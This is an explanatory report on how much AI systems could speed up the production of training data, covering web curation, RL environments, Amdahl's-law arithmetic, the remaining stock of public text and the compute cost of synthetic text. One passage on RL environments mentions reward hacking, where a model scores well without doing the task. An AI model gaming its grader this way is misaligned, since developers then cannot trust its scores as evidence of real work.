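# How far AI could speed up the production of training data, including synthetic data

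## What training data is and what it means to produce it faster

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, all of which someone has to find, write, check or build. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, starts as a very large array of numbers that holds nothing useful. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the model's output resembles the training examples or scores well on the tasks it attempts. Text is usually measured in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and a large model may now learn from more than ten trillion of them.

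People used to do nearly all of this work, with the help of ordinary software. AI systems now do a growing part of it, such as writing the filters that discard bad web pages, writing mathematics problems, and building the simulated settings in which other models are trained. If AI systems did most of the work, how much faster it could go would depend on the kind of data and on what "faster" means.

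### The training stages and what each consumes

Developers train a model in stages that use different data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from an open project by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models and gives the amount of data used in each stage. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The team's own pipelines wrote roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the pretraining collection, so machine-written data is no longer a minor part of it.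 Pretraining takes most of the compute (the calculation and the chips that supply it). At the leading developers, it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Many developers then add a shorter stage, mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses more carefully chosen text. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, more worked reasoning and some trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent carrying out a task.

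Post-training shapes a model's skills and behaviour, and it has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with a good response. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task without being given a worked answer, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or checks a final answer, or it may draw on people's judgements of which response they prefer. The K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, each in a setting such as a search engine or a simulated user.

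Tokens, the usual measure of data, work poorly for reinforcement learning because the model learns from text it generates during the training run. The task, the setting and the grader must exist beforehand, and together they make up an RL environment. "More data" in reinforcement learning therefore means more distinct tasks whose graders a developer can trust.

### Five sources

The oldest source of training data is existing text, such as web pages, books, papers and program code. The work is curation, which means extracting the text, removing duplicates, filtering out rubbish and choosing how much of each kind of text to include. Models can also write training text, for example by rewriting a web page as questions and answers or by solving a problem step by step. This text takes compute to generate and more compute to check.

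RL environments are closer to software than to text. The research institute Epoch AI interviewed people in this business and found that math and coding tasks came first, and that office tasks, such as filing reports or manipulating spreadsheets, are now growing quickly. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Closing these loopholes takes repeated revision.

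Human expertise is knowledge that people have but have not written down in usable form. A developer can pay a lawyer or a chemist to demonstrate a task, grade attempts at it, or explain what a good answer contains. Finally, the physical world supplies measurements, such as how a robot's grip fails on a wet glass or how a compound behaves in a cell. Each measurement takes as long to collect as the event takes to happen.

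In practice, a single dataset can combine these sources. An expert may design the task inside an RL environment, and a model may rewrite text that a person wrote. When considering how fast a dataset can be produced, it is usually best to classify it by its slowest source.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

A developer's data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. Tom Davidson makes this distinction in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) and credits it to Herbie Bradley.

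A developer short on quantity needs more of the kinds of data it already has, such as more coding environments at the same level of difficulty. Quality is how well the data demonstrates a skill it already contains. Adding expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems improves quality, and so does deleting bad solutions, even though that leaves less data. Data lacks coverage when skills or knowledge are missing altogether. Davidson's example is a dataset full of finished financial models in Excel with no record of how anyone built them.

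Quantity is the easiest thing for AI systems to supply, because they can imitate existing samples and compare new ones against them. Quality requires a way to tell better samples from worse ones. Coverage is harder still, because it requires information that the existing samples lack. For example, producing a million more finished spreadsheets, however quickly, doesn't show the order in which an analyst filled in the cells or what the analyst tried and abandoned. A model can guess at these steps, but someone who knows the job has to confirm the guess, or it has to be tested on the job itself.

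### What "faster" can mean

If a company announces that its AI agents have made data production a hundred times faster, it might be referring to throughput (the number of tokens or tasks produced per day), the cost of each item, or the number of days until a model has actually improved.

Throughput and cost per item often improve together, but using ten times as many chips gives ten times the output at the same cost per item. That cost can already be low. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four automatic methods of producing RL environments. Each method used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens and built 194 to 210 candidate tasks to produce 100 verified environments. That is 23,000 to 29,000 tokens per environment, or under 30 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

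*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how long the Allen Institute for AI took to train an open model with 32 billion parameters. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs (the chips that do the calculation). Pretraining and the stages attached to it took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine, partly because the team ran its stages several times with different settings. For example, four parallel fine-tuning runs lasted 36 hours, and evaluating, merging and confirming the results took roughly 12 hours more. The 56 days cover training, testing and recovering from crashes, but not developing the recipe, which the team had already worked out on smaller models.

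The mid-training mix for this model held 100 billion tokens. As a hypothetical example, if a pipeline made 10 billion tokens a day and the training run could not start until the mix was complete, producing the mix would add 10 days to that schedule, for a total of 66. A pipeline 1,000 times faster would finish the mix in about 14 minutes, but the project would still take 56 days, making it only 1.18 times faster overall. If the team prepared the mix during pretraining, the faster pipeline would save no time.

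The surplus text would not help through volume alone, either. Each GPU in the Olmo 3 run processed 1,960 tokens per second, or about 170 billion tokens a day for the whole cluster running without interruption. Anything the pipeline produces beyond that rate sits in storage. Data can shorten the training run only if it is better, so that the model reaches the same performance after fewer tokens.

A developer mostly learns whether new data is better by training a model on it. Quicker checks can mislead. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which describes an open mid-training recipe, found that quick measurements of the model before post-training did not reliably match the results after it. The project therefore evaluated each candidate after a short, fixed round of fine-tuning. Each round uses chips and takes time, and a faster data pipeline does not shorten it.

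### The partial-speedup formula

The arithmetic behind these examples is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers devised to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Let p be the share of the total time that goes on the accelerated work, and let s be the speedup of that work. Then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. It is the sum of the unaccelerated part, 1 − p, and the accelerated part, which has shrunk from p to p/s.

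If a data project lasts 100 days and AI systems do 70 days of that work 30 times faster, those 70 days shrink to about 2.3. The other 30 days, which might go to expert review or waiting for test runs, don't change, so the project now takes about 32.3 days, an overall speedup of about 3.1 times. Even if the AI systems finished their part instantly, the remaining 30 days would limit the overall speedup to about 3.3 times.

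| Share accelerated (p) | 3 times faster | 30 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 23 | 91 | 100 |

If AI systems speed up 70% of the process by a factor of 30, a further thirtyfold improvement in that part barely increases the overall speedup, while raising the share to 90% more than doubles it. The estimate of this share, p, is therefore the main one to check in any forecast of very fast data production. p must be a share of elapsed time, so work that runs alongside something slower does not count toward it, however many hours that work used to take.

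The formula assumes that the job stays the same, but people tend to change the job when part of it becomes much faster, and this can substantially change the overall speedup. For example, the AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, asked what this implies for a researcher's total output, assuming that coding once filled half the working day. Amdahl's law with p = 0.5 and s = 8 gives a speedup of 1.8, and the limit is 2 however fast coding becomes. Kwa's simplest model gives 2.8, the square root of eight, because it allows extra code to partly make up for other work that has not sped up. Kwa also points out that if the other work were a strict bottleneck and researchers divided their time sensibly, code output could not have more than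 doubled.

These figures are less reliable than they appear. Some of the extra code may be padding, or tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree. But the same principle applies to data. If cheap RL environments can replace some costly expert demonstrations, the real gain will exceed the formula's answer. They cannot replace recordings of a factory machine that no dataset yet describes, so the formula's limit still applies there. Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a general model of AI's effect on research from the same factors: the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

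### Why forecasters ask

Several forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend on fast data production. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the reasoning behind the scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *Situational Awareness* is that AI systems will first automate AI research and then, within a few months, generate the synthetic data and practice environments for their successors. This would feed a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without much new hardware. Davidson expects data shortages to slow such an explosion but not to stop it. Past progress may also have depended on better data. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter offers a guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold, and suggests that better data may account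 for most of the decline. If so, extrapolating that trend also means assuming that data will keep improving.

Critics reply that the kind of data that matters cannot be produced quickly. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for AI developers, told Transformer that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop." Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, argued that much of the skill of AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He thought that recording experts at work would take months and that the first attempt would fail. The two camps are partly talking about different data. The optimists' best examples are mathematics and code, where a program can check answers and more compute yields more data. Reed is concerned with skills that existing data doesn't cover and the time it would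 take to collect that data.

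## Collecting and filtering text that already exists

Most raw web text is unusable for training. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared the data for the open model Olmo 3, they started with 252.6 billion web documents and discarded more than 96% of them before choosing a training mix. Software carries out nearly every step of this work, so AI systems could plausibly take over most of it. The time saved would depend on the test runs that show which text is worth keeping, and on how much text people have written.

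### From web crawl to training mix

The documents came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team extracted the readable text from each page's code and used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. It then removed duplicates in three passes.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Initial web collection | 252.6 billion |
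| Simple rules | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Near-copies are pages that differ only in details such as a header or footer. The last pass works inside documents and deletes long passages that recur across the collection, leaving at least one copy of each.

Next, the team scored the remaining documents with a quality classifier, a small program that learns to tell good examples from bad ones. The good examples were mainly questions with helpful answers and conversations with chatbots, and the bad ones were ordinary web text, so "quality" here means resemblance to the good examples the team chose. A second classifier sorted the documents by topic. Together, the two classifiers divided the collection into 480 groups (24 topics, each with 20 levels of quality).

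To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many small test models, each with 30 million parameters and a different mix of topics. It used about five models per topic, so 24 topics need about 120 models. Training that many takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of the final 32-billion-parameter run. The team used the models' scores to fit a formula that predicts how any mix will perform, and then searched for the best mix. It tested the chosen web mix on models with a billion parameters, where the average result improved but results on 13 of 54 tasks got worse.

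Within each topic, the team repeated the best text and dropped the worst. In one example, it dropped the bottom 40% and used the top 5% seven times. The final mix held 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.3 trillion. The pool kept changing during this work because some sources arrived late and the team kept revising its filters. To avoid repeating every test, the team froze the existing mix as a single ingredient and tested only how much of the new material to add.

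### What AI systems can take over

AI coding agents can already write most of this software. An agent can write a rule against a new kind of spam in minutes and check it on a sample of pages. Choosing between two sensible filters takes longer, because the developer has to train a model on the output of each.

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) automated both writing a filter and testing it. Their agent received facts about each document, such as its length, the variety of its wording and how easily a small model could predict it. The agent then wrote a program that selected about 2.6% of the documents in a 400-billion-token corpus. To test the program, the system trained a 125-million-parameter model on a sample of the selection, which took about ten minutes, and the agent used the resulting score to revise the program. Each search had 200 steps, so the tests alone would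 take about 33 hours if run one after another, however quickly the agent wrote its programs.

The best programs beat several human-designed filters, but only because those filters did worse than random selection on a corpus that NVIDIA had already curated. The best program scored slightly better than random selection, at 0.9475 bits per byte compared with 0.9484. Bits per byte is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. This advantage over random selection held up to about 900 million parameters and vanished at 1.3 billion. An agent that relies on quick tests with small models can therefore find improvements that don't carry over to larger ones.

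*Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fully testing one cleaning strategy takes thousands of GPU hours, because differences often appear only after hundreds of billions of training tokens. The paper's system replaces most of these tests with a model's ratings. One model writes cleaning instructions, a second applies them to 500 documents, and a third rates 50 of the results from 1 to 10 and describes the remaining problems. This loop runs 30 times for each kind of text.

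Mi and colleagues used the winning instructions to clean 672 billion tokens of academic web text, which left 504 billion. Across 18 tests, 3-billion-parameter models trained on the cleaned text scored an average of 3.96 points higher than those trained on the raw text. They also scored 1.7 points higher than models trained on DCLM, a well-known open corpus. That comparison is less informative, because DCLM covers the web in general, while the cleaned corpus holds only academic text on technical subjects and its largest gains were on tests of knowledge. The rating model's scores were still useful, because the strategies it rated highly produced models that scored 2.93 points higher than those produced by weaker strategies.

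In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary coding agents could run the whole data curation loop without a purpose-built system around them, mainly on data that pairs images with text. The agents had ten attempts to choose 10,000 training examples out of 665,000. The best agent recovered 59% of the improvement from training on all the examples, while two published methods recovered 52% and 54%. Fewer than ten of more than 500 attempts crashed.

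However, the agents mostly adjusted proportions and length limits and rarely tried a new kind of method. When Kang and colleagues required them to find, implement and adapt a published method at each attempt, the best result beat the published baselines using a tenth as much data. Results also kept improving up to 50 attempts. Agents can therefore use extra test runs to produce better data, which makes the supply of test runs more important.

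A few decisions also need people because they depend on whether a document was meant to be public. Ettinger and colleagues had to remove private information from millions of PDF files. A training set can include a conference paper that gives a person's name and employer, but it should not include a bank statement with the same details. Human annotators helped work out which kinds of document were meant for the public, and AI models then applied the resulting rules to about 156 million files. Because a modest amount of human judgement covered so many files, relying on it need not slow the process much.

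### How much past progress came from better data

If curation has driven much of AI's past progress, automating it could matter a great deal. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, published an experiment that tries to separate the effect of better data from the effect of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger selection from crawls of the whole web.

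Patel and Han paired each recipe with each corpus and trained models at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each combination, they looked for how best to split compute between a larger model and more text. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks mostly made up of multiple-choice questions. They could not use how well each model predicted its own corpus, because some corpora are easier to predict than others.

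They expressed the results as compute multipliers. If a model needs 12 times as much compute to reach a certain score with the old corpus as with the new one, the multiplier is 12. At the largest budget, switching from 2019 to 2025 data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and switching from 2019 to 2025 recipes gave 3.7.

Improvements to the recipe and to the corpus seemed largely independent. At one budget, the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. When Patel and Han changed recipe and corpus together, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44.

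There are good reasons not to apply the 12.0 to today's leading models. The largest budget was about 30,000 times smaller than that of GPT-3, a 2020 model. Small models have little capacity to spare for junk, so they benefit more from filtering than large ones. The tests also favour text that helps with everyday multiple-choice questions, which is probably why The Pile, a varied corpus that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText.

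Even the ranking of the corpora can change. UltraFineWeb, which represents 2025 in the experiment, scored six points below the older DCLM corpus when Mi and colleagues tested both with roughly 900 times as much compute and a wider set of benchmarks. Patel and Han also compared only selections of existing text, and did not test synthetic data or material that developers had paid experts to write.

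The omission matters when comparing their result with an argument the researcher Beren Millidge made in August 2025. Forecasters often split AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything that compute doesn't explain. Millidge argued that much of this remainder comes from better data. For example, Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this the best argument for the view that its writers know of, though Millidge based it on experience in the field rather than detailed measurements.

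Much of the better data Millidge had in mind is synthetic text and expert answers aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Patel and Han's result therefore supports a narrower claim, that better selection of web text alone brought large gains to small models. It does not show how much the synthetic text and expert answers contributed.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer evidence for the opposite view in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They attribute most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 to two changes in algorithms whose benefits grow with compute. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They estimate that this produced a 352-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. The second, worth 3.7-fold, was the discovery in 2022 that developers should increase model size and training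 data in proportion. The other changes they counted produced a combined gain of only 2.6-fold, and all these gains multiply to a total of about 3,360-fold.

These numbers are extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to compute budgets thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. They cited an estimate from earlier studies, of up to a threefold gain from data improvements, but considered it too uncertain to include in the total. They suggested that data selection might explain part of the progress they could not account for.

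The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. The transformer dates from 2017, so every recipe that Patel and Han tested already used it. They also gave every combination a good balance of model size and data, which removes the gain from the 2022 discovery. Their 3.7 therefore covers only the smaller changes to model recipes, and it is close to the 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues found for those changes. It is quite possible that the transformer brought the largest single gain of the past decade and that data has improved more than model recipes since then.

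The two explanations have different consequences for automated research. An algorithm whose benefits grow with compute can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without large budgets may miss it. Data selection looks easier to study. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Patel in an interview that better pretraining data has come mostly from learning which text helps and from tedious filtering, and very little from paying experts to write. If he is right, researchers can improve curation by running experiments on some GPUs, and automated researchers could speed this up.

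Patel and Han accept that their results are compatible with such a speedup. Their main reservation is that nearly all the corpora they compared were selected from the same web crawls, and selecting from a fixed collection can yield only limited gains. The fading gains in the AutoData experiment are another reason for caution, since small tests are useful only if their results carry over to large models.

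### How much public text is left

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, published in 2024, estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for some repetition. Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the full stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

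The date when the stock of text runs out depends on how developers use their compute. Many overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than would be ideal for training alone, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Epoch AI projected that the stock would last until 2027 if developers used five times the compute-optimal ratio of text to model size, and would run out in 2025 if they used 100 times that ratio.

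Known training sets are still at most about a tenth of the limit. According to IFP's policy proposal *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), the largest whose size was known or estimated was that of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 30 trillion tokens. But continued growth would soon close that gap. In a later report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. If model size and data grow in proportion, that requires about 32 times the data, which would take 30 trillion tokens to nearly 1,000 trillion, the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI still considers the problem surmountable, but it relies on synthetic data and other media such as images to make up the shortfall.

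Better curation can enlarge the stock of high-quality text. In 2022 Epoch AI expected this text to run out by 2024. It then raised its estimate of the stock about fivefold, after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform collections of books and papers as training data. Another such discovery would delay the shortage further, but faster filtering alone would not produce one. Developers could also train larger models on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that this could be equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before the benefit levels off.

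### What repetition buys

Developers can also use the same text more than once. Each full pass through a dataset is an epoch. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by asking how much fresh text would have produced an equally good model:

value of a repeated token = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U is the number of unique tokens, D is the total number of tokens the model trains on, including repeats, and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same result in a single pass. Suppose five passes through 100 billion tokens produce as good a model as one pass through 300 billion fresh tokens. The 400 billion repeated tokens are then worth 200 billion fresh ones, so each repeated token has a value of 0.5.

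In their main experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens, which is almost no loss. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after a number of epochs that depends on the training tokens per parameter:

epochs at half value ≈ 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

where N is the number of parameters. This comes to about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. At those points, the repeated dataset does the work of one that is 3 to 5.5 times larger. Epoch AI allowed for a similar factor, 2 to 5, in its estimate of the stock.

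Repeating text many more times can do harm. With a fixed amount of unique text, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the penalty grows more than proportionally with repetition, and is larger for larger models and smaller datasets. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that larger datasets tolerate more repetition, using datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. In all three papers, the effect of repetition depends on how much unique text there is relative to the size of the model. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

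The need to repeat text also limits how strict a filter can be. If the Olmo 3 team had kept only the best tenth of its 9.3-trillion-token pool, it would have had to repeat that text more than six times to fill the same training run. The very best text may be worth repeating that often, and the team did repeat some of it seven times. But an AI system that became much better at recognising excellent pages would soon be limited by how few there are.

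### Private and undigitised text

Far more data exists outside the public web than on it. IFP cites an estimate that the world has digitised about 180 zettabytes, roughly a billion times the size of Llama 4 Behemoth's training set. This comparison exaggerates the opportunity, because the total includes data such as sensor readings and financial transactions and doesn't measure how much useful text there is. More importantly, IFP argues that the obstacle is access, since hospitals, banks and companies hold large amounts of carefully checked information that AI developers can't simply collect.

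The data's owners have good reasons not to share it. Once they hand over a copy, they lose control of how others use it, and any buyer could start selling the same information. Privacy law also restricts what they may share. Epoch AI thought developers were unlikely to use private messages on a large scale, both for legal reasons and because rival companies hold the messages on separate platforms. IFP proposes systems that would let owners decide which AI outputs their data supports and receive payment each time. It recommends a US government programme to develop these systems, which would take years to set up and spread.

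Documents that are hard for software to read are an easier problem to solve. Ettinger and colleagues collected 238 million PDF files, mostly from academic sites, and used an AI model to convert them into plain text. After filtering, this added almost a trillion tokens to their pool. AI clearly speeds up this kind of work. But their crawler followed websites' instructions about what it could copy and did not bypass paywalls, so a better conversion model would not have given them the paywalled papers.

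Developers also have to scan paper archives. Suppose a developer spends 12 months negotiating with a library, two months scanning its collection, and one month extracting and filtering the text. If AI systems made the last step 30 times faster, the project would take about 14 months instead of 15. Without any AI speedup, a standard licence that cut the negotiation to two months would shorten the project to five months.

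## Generating text with models

A developer that can't get enough text from people can have a model write more. The developer doesn't need to negotiate with a library, and people have to write very little. But it takes a lot of compute to generate the text and then test whether it improves a model.

The table shows the five main methods, with invented examples. The first two start from a gardener's forum post: "tomatos kept going black underneath, turns out i was watering all over the place. every 2 days now and its stopped."

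| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The forum post | "A gardener's tomatoes developed black patches underneath. The problem stopped once the gardener watered them every two days." |
| Expanding a small corpus | The forum post and several instructions | A question with its answer, a watering guide, a conversation between neighbours, and a table of symptoms and remedies |
| Writing textbooks | The topic "watering vegetables" and a readership of beginners | "Plants carry calcium to their fruit in water. If watering is irregular, tomatoes can develop blossom-end rot." An exercise follows. |
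| Adding worked reasoning | "Eight plants need 3 litres each every two days, so a 120-litre tank lasts ten days." | The same sentence with the missing steps: each watering takes 24 litres, the tank holds five waterings, and five waterings cover ten days |
| Distillation | "Why are my tomatoes black underneath?" | A stronger model's full answer, which a weaker model then learns to imitate |

### How the methods work

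Rephrasing rewrites a text in a new form, with the aim of keeping its content the same. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many versions of this method in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and used the best ones to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. They prompted a small model to rewrite web pages as tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions, tables, or mathematics problems with worked solutions. In their tests, they trained new models on a mixture of rewritten text and ordinary web pages.

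Long documents need more care because models tend to shorten them when rewriting them. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, describes a pipeline that splits each document into segments, rewrites them in order with the earlier text as context, and joins the results. The pipeline also compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of the original.

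The rewriting model can learn which rewrites are useful. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) introduces SynPro, a system that trains its rewriter with reinforcement learning. The rewriter scores well if its text is well written, faithful to the source, and about something the model in training has not yet learned. When that model stops improving, the system updates the rewriter and produces a new batch of text from the same documents.

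Models can expand a small corpus by rewriting each document many times. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) generated up to 32 versions of each of 164,000 web documents. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, worked better than shuffling the versions among unrelated documents. Expansion suits narrow fields with little text. In *MetaSynth*, one model directs several "expert" agents to keep the output varied, and 25 million generated tokens were enough to adapt a model with 7 billion parameters to finance and biomedicine.

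Tom Davidson of Forethought expects that if AI systems begin to invent new research techniques, AI companies will need synthetic data to teach models about them. Today's models learned about the transformer from a huge number of tutorials, forum answers and programs, as well as the original paper. A new technique would have only a few write-ups, so AI systems would have to generate a similarly varied collection of text and code.

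Developers generate textbook-style material from a list of topics instead of a document. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, drew keywords from random web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model write chapters on them for different audiences. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens and often included exercises. With this method, the model supplies the facts as well as the wording. In the table's example, the forum post never mentioned calcium, so the claim about calcium is only as reliable as the model that wrote it.

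Models can add worked reasoning to training data in at least two ways. Kim and colleagues split each document at several points and asked a model to explain how the next part follows from what came before. They then inserted these explanations, which averaged about 424 tokens, into the document. *Matrix* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used models to find web pages that contain reasoning, extract a question from each, and write out the steps to an answer.

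In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation overlaps with the other methods, because a model that rewrites training text can add information that the model being trained lacks.

### What a trillion tokens costs

When a language model writes a token, it uses each of its active parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, or two floating-point operations. (Some models activate only part of the network for each token. Kimi K2 activates 32 billion of its trillion parameters.) Training on a token costs about three times as much, because the training procedure must also work out how to adjust each parameter. For a model with N active parameters and D tokens:

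generation ≈ 2 × N × D

training ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token, so generating a trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If each chip sustains 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 10,000 chips perform 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finish in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Training a model of the same size on the text would take the same chips about 83 hours.

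A trillion tokens is about 750 billion English words. At 1,000 words an hour, people would need 750 million hours to write them, or 375,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. If Davidson's collection of texts about a new technique had a million documents of 2,000 tokens each, the same cluster would write it in 200 seconds. The experiments that show how the technique behaves would take longer.

The cost rises quickly if the developer throws most of the text away. If it keeps one draft in ten, the model has to write 10 trillion tokens to produce one trillion, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and nearly 12 days. In general, if k is the share of drafts that the developer keeps:

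generation ≈ 2 × N × D / k

When the model that generates the drafts and the model trained on them are the same size, generation takes more compute than training if the developer keeps less than a third of the drafts. If the developer keeps one in ten, generation takes more than three times as much, not counting the compute for judging the drafts.

Rejecting bad sources before a model writes anything from them takes much less compute than rejecting them afterwards. Wang and colleagues set out to make reasoning problems from 25 million web pages, and only 5.45% of the pages got through. A 3-billion-parameter model rejected about 90% of the pages with a one-word answer for each, so the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the problems did not have to process them.

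Rewriting takes more compute than writing from scratch, because the model also has to read the source. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) count 4N per rewritten token, half for reading and half for writing, assuming the source and the rewrite are equally long. Producing the trillion tokens by rewriting would then take 56 hours instead of 28.

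The compute that generation adds therefore depends heavily on the size of the model generating the text relative to the student. If a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrites text for a 22-billion-parameter student, rewriting a token takes about 5% as much compute as training on it. If a 100-billion-parameter teacher writes answers for a 10-billion-parameter student, generating each token takes more than three times as much compute as training on it.

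### Throughput in practice

Real pipelines are slower than this arithmetic suggests. A model writes one token at a time, so a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory unless it handles many documents at once. FinePhrase's 1.7-billion-parameter generator wrote about 9,200 tokens per second on each H100 chip. Counting both reading and writing, each chip performed about 6 × 10^13 FLOP per second, roughly a third of the rate assumed above. At the same efficiency, the 100-billion-parameter model would need about a week to rewrite a trillion tokens.

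Niklaus and colleagues produced the FinePhrase dataset in about 14,700 chip-hours, or six days on 100 chips. People writing at 1,000 words an hour would have needed about 180,000 working years. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 chip-hours because its generator had 70 billion parameters. FinePhrase's smaller generator produced about 30 times as many tokens per chip-hour, and models trained on FinePhrase scored higher than those trained on REWIRE.

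More elaborate methods are slower. Matrix, a system from Wang and colleagues at Meta, coordinates many agents that each do part of a job. In one test, two simulated speakers discussed exam questions until they agreed on an answer. Using an 8-billion-parameter model on 248 older A100 chips, Matrix produced a million conversations containing 2 billion tokens in 4 hours and 17 minutes. That is about 1.9 million tokens per chip-hour, compared with 33 million for FinePhrase. The speakers agreed on the correct answer only about 48% of the time, so a developer who wanted only correct conversations would have to discard around half.

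Matrix was still 6.8 times faster than the original software for this task on the same chips. The original used one central program to direct every conversation, and that program could not keep up. Matrix instead passes each conversation directly from agent to agent. AI coding agents could plausibly find more improvements like this. Once the chips are fully busy, better coordination can't speed up generation any further. To produce usable data faster, a developer then needs more chips, generators that use less compute, or a higher share of usable drafts.

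Compute therefore limits text generation far more than labour does. People still choose the sources and write the instructions, but one instruction can apply to a billion pages. AI systems could write instructions faster, and Niklaus and colleagues report that the choice of instruction matters more than the size of the generator. But finding good instructions also takes compute. The team generated more than a trillion tokens in its experiments, over twice as many as the finished dataset contains. In each test, it trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, which would take about three hours on the team's 64 chips at the rate assumed above.

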